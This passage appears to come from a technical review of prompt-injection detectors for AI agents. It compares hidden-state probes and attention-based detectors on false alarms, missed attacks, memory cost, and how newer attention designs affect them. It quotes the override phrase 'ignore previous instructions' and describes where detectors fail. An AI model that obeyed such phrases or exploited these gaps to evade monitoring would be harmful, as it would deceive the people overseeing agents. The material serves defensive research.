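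Probes that use hidden states instead of words have the same problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tested six open models on AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of harmless text. The first was the same moment of the same task without the injection. The second had the formatting of an attack but contained a harmless notice. The third was an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows the median share that the probes flagged at their default threshold:

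| Harmless text | Standard training | Training with matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

Both kinds of probe had an AUROC close to 1.00 on the standard test, so it couldn't distinguish them. The improvement came from adding harmless examples of the first two kinds to the training data. False alarms also fell on instructions to human readers, which the probes never trained on. In applications that the probes hadn't trained on, the improved version still raised few false alarms, but it caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard version.

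If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, the standard probes would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, and the improved ones 74,000. At one second per check, that is 88 hours versus 21. When the researchers set stricter thresholds, chosen to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the two versions needed about the same number of checks, but the improved probes caught 95% of successful attacks and the standard ones 79%. This improvement came mostly from a better training method rather than the added examples.

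### What else can move attention

A detector based on attention doesn't react to words directly, but harmless text can still shift a model's attention away from the user's instruction. The evidence is uneven:

- *Long tool outputs: measured.* The tracker had this problem both in the AgentDojo tests of Kawasaki and Lee and on the long documents of Liu and colleagues, who also tried cutting the documents into segments. For most detectors, shorter segments led to fewer misses but more false alarms, and no length gave a good balance.
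- *Legitimate instructions in documents: partly measured.* Jia and colleagues gave the tracker harmless tool results, half of which contained an instruction that supported the user's task. It flagged between 1% and 15% of the whole set, depending on the field. They don't report the two halves separately, so the rate for results with instructions could be anywhere from zero to about 30%.
- *Quoted attacks: conjecture.* A security newsletter might quote the phrase "ignore previous instructions" as an example, and the tracker's early-layer heads could respond to the wording alone. Neither Hung and colleagues nor Kawasaki and Lee tested the tracker on a set like NotInject.

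Before letting the detector block inputs, an operator could record its scores on ordinary traffic for a few weeks and check which harmless inputs fall below the threshold. This would measure the actual false-positive rate, but not how often the detector needlessly rejects failed attacks, which Qin and colleagues count separately.

### The memory cost of attention maps

Detectors that use attention need little computing time. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, Attention Tracker and AttnDA each delayed prompt processing by at most a few milliseconds. By comparison, the detection method MELON runs each agent step twice, and SmoothLLM needs 10 to 50 runs per request.

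Memory use is the more serious problem. At 2,048 tokens, storing the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB. A classifier that used hidden states needed only 2.2 GB.

The increase is so large because the software stored a complete attention map for every head, with one row and one column for each token. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, $T$ tokens and $b$ bytes per weight, the maps take up

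$$L\,H\,T^2\,b$$

bytes. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama 3 8B, needs about 8 GB for 2,048 tokens at two bytes per weight, which is close to the measured increase of 7.9 GB. Doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the requirement.

Most of this is unnecessary. Attention Tracker, AttnDA and BASIS use only the attention of the prompt's last token, which is a single row of each map. Software could also process one layer at a time, keep the last row and delete the rest before moving on. For the same model, the three approaches would need roughly this much memory:

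| Tokens in the prompt | All maps | One layer's maps at a time | Last rows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 GB | 0.25 GB | 4 MB |
| 8,192 | 128 GB | 4 GB | 16 MB |
| 32,768 | 2,048 GB | 64 GB | 64 MB |

Kawasaki and Lee propose the last-row version as a future improvement but didn't build it. The large increase they measured therefore comes from their implementation, not from attention-based detection in general.

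### Why fast software discards the weights

Even one layer's maps are a problem for a company that serves a model to many users, because its software normally never creates a complete map. Writing a large map to a graphics processor's main memory and reading it back is slow, so fast attention programs (the best known is FlashAttention) process the tokens in small blocks and keep only running totals.

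For one query, let $m$ be the largest score so far, $s$ the running sum of exponentials and $o$ the running weighted sum of value vectors. When a new block $B$ arrives with scores $z_j$ and values $v_j$, the program updates them like this:

$$m'=\max\big(m,\max_{j\in B}z_j\big),\quad s'=e^{m-m'}s+\sum_{j\in B}e^{z_j-m'},\quad o'=e^{m-m'}o+\sum_{j\in B}e^{z_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, $o/s$ is exactly the output of the softmax formula. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent.

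The program can't record a token's final weight as it processes each block, because the weight depends on scores it hasn't calculated yet. For example, if four tokens have scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0 and are processed in two blocks of two, the first token appears to have a weight of 0.95 after the first block. Its true weight of 0.89 is known only after the second block, and by then the program has discarded the first block's scores.

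A detector can recover the last row of attention weights afterwards. The keys of all tokens are still in the KV cache, so for each head the software only has to take the last token's query, compute its dot products with the stored keys and apply a softmax. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the full calculation involves $T(T+1)/2$ scores per head, while the last row involves only $T$. At 2,048 tokens, this adds about a thousandth to the score calculations the model already performs. The main obstacle is adding this step to software that developers have optimised for speed.

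The saving is smaller for detectors that use more of the attention map. AlignSentinel uses the attention from every token of a tool result to every token of the user's request. With a 4,000-token result and a 50-token request, that is 200,000 pairs for each head, or about 0.4 GB for a model with 1,024 heads. Its simpler version needs only the average for each head, so the software could keep a running total and store almost nothing. The more accurate version processes each pair before averaging, so it must calculate every pair's weights in all heads.

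### Models with other kinds of attention

Newer designs change what a detector can measure. The consequences below follow from how these designs work, but we would need to test detectors to know how much these effects matter in practice.

*Sparse attention* skips blocks of text that seem irrelevant to the current token and gives them a weight of exactly zero. If a head skips the block that contains the user's instruction, the instruction's share drops to zero even on a harmless prompt. If the head skips both the instruction and the data, the BASIS ratio also becomes zero, because of the tiny constant in its denominator. The detector would then treat a head that skips both as one that attends only to the data, so a developer would have to handle this case separately.

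*Gated attention* keeps the attention weights but can switch off a head's output afterwards. An email could therefore attract most of a head's attention without affecting the reply, because the gate is closed. A detector could scale each head's contribution by the size of its gate, which takes little compute to record.

*Linear attention* causes a bigger problem. It replaces the exponential with a function $\phi$ that the model applies to queries and keys separately, which lets it compress all earlier tokens into one matrix $S$ and one vector $n$ of fixed size:

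$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)v_i^{\top},\qquad n_i=n_{i-1}+\phi(k_i),\qquad \text{output}_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top}S_i}{\phi(q_i)^{\top}n_i}$$

The matrix mixes the instruction and the email, so a detector can't read their shares from it. A detector could calculate the equivalent weights from the individual keys, but a main advantage of this design is that the model doesn't have to store them. Many variants also gradually reduce the influence of older text, which a detector would have to account for.

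Models that mix different kinds of layers, such as Qwen3.6, have fewer heads that an attention-based detector can use. A probe on hidden states doesn't have this limitation, because every layer produces hidden states whatever kind of attention it uses.

### Access, and what companies run

Customers of a closed commercial model can't read its attention, but they could have a smaller open model process the same email and monitor that model instead. But this adds another model run and shows only what influences the small model. Attacks that often work on a small model may rarely work on a large one, as happened in Dong and colleagues' AgentDojo runs.

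Developers have the necessary access but may still find the method computationally demanding. The DeepMind team tested Attention Tracker on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than Gemini, because of the computation needed to run the experiment on Gemini. The team regards the tracker as a first step and recommends more research on how to analyse attention and adjust thresholds.

Published accounts of deployed systems describe signals other than attention. The browser agent whose pages went into BrowseSafe++ uses a language-model classifier and 25 text patterns. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. Companies also use probes on hidden states to detect other risks, and placing them in front of larger classifiers has cut costs more than tenfold.
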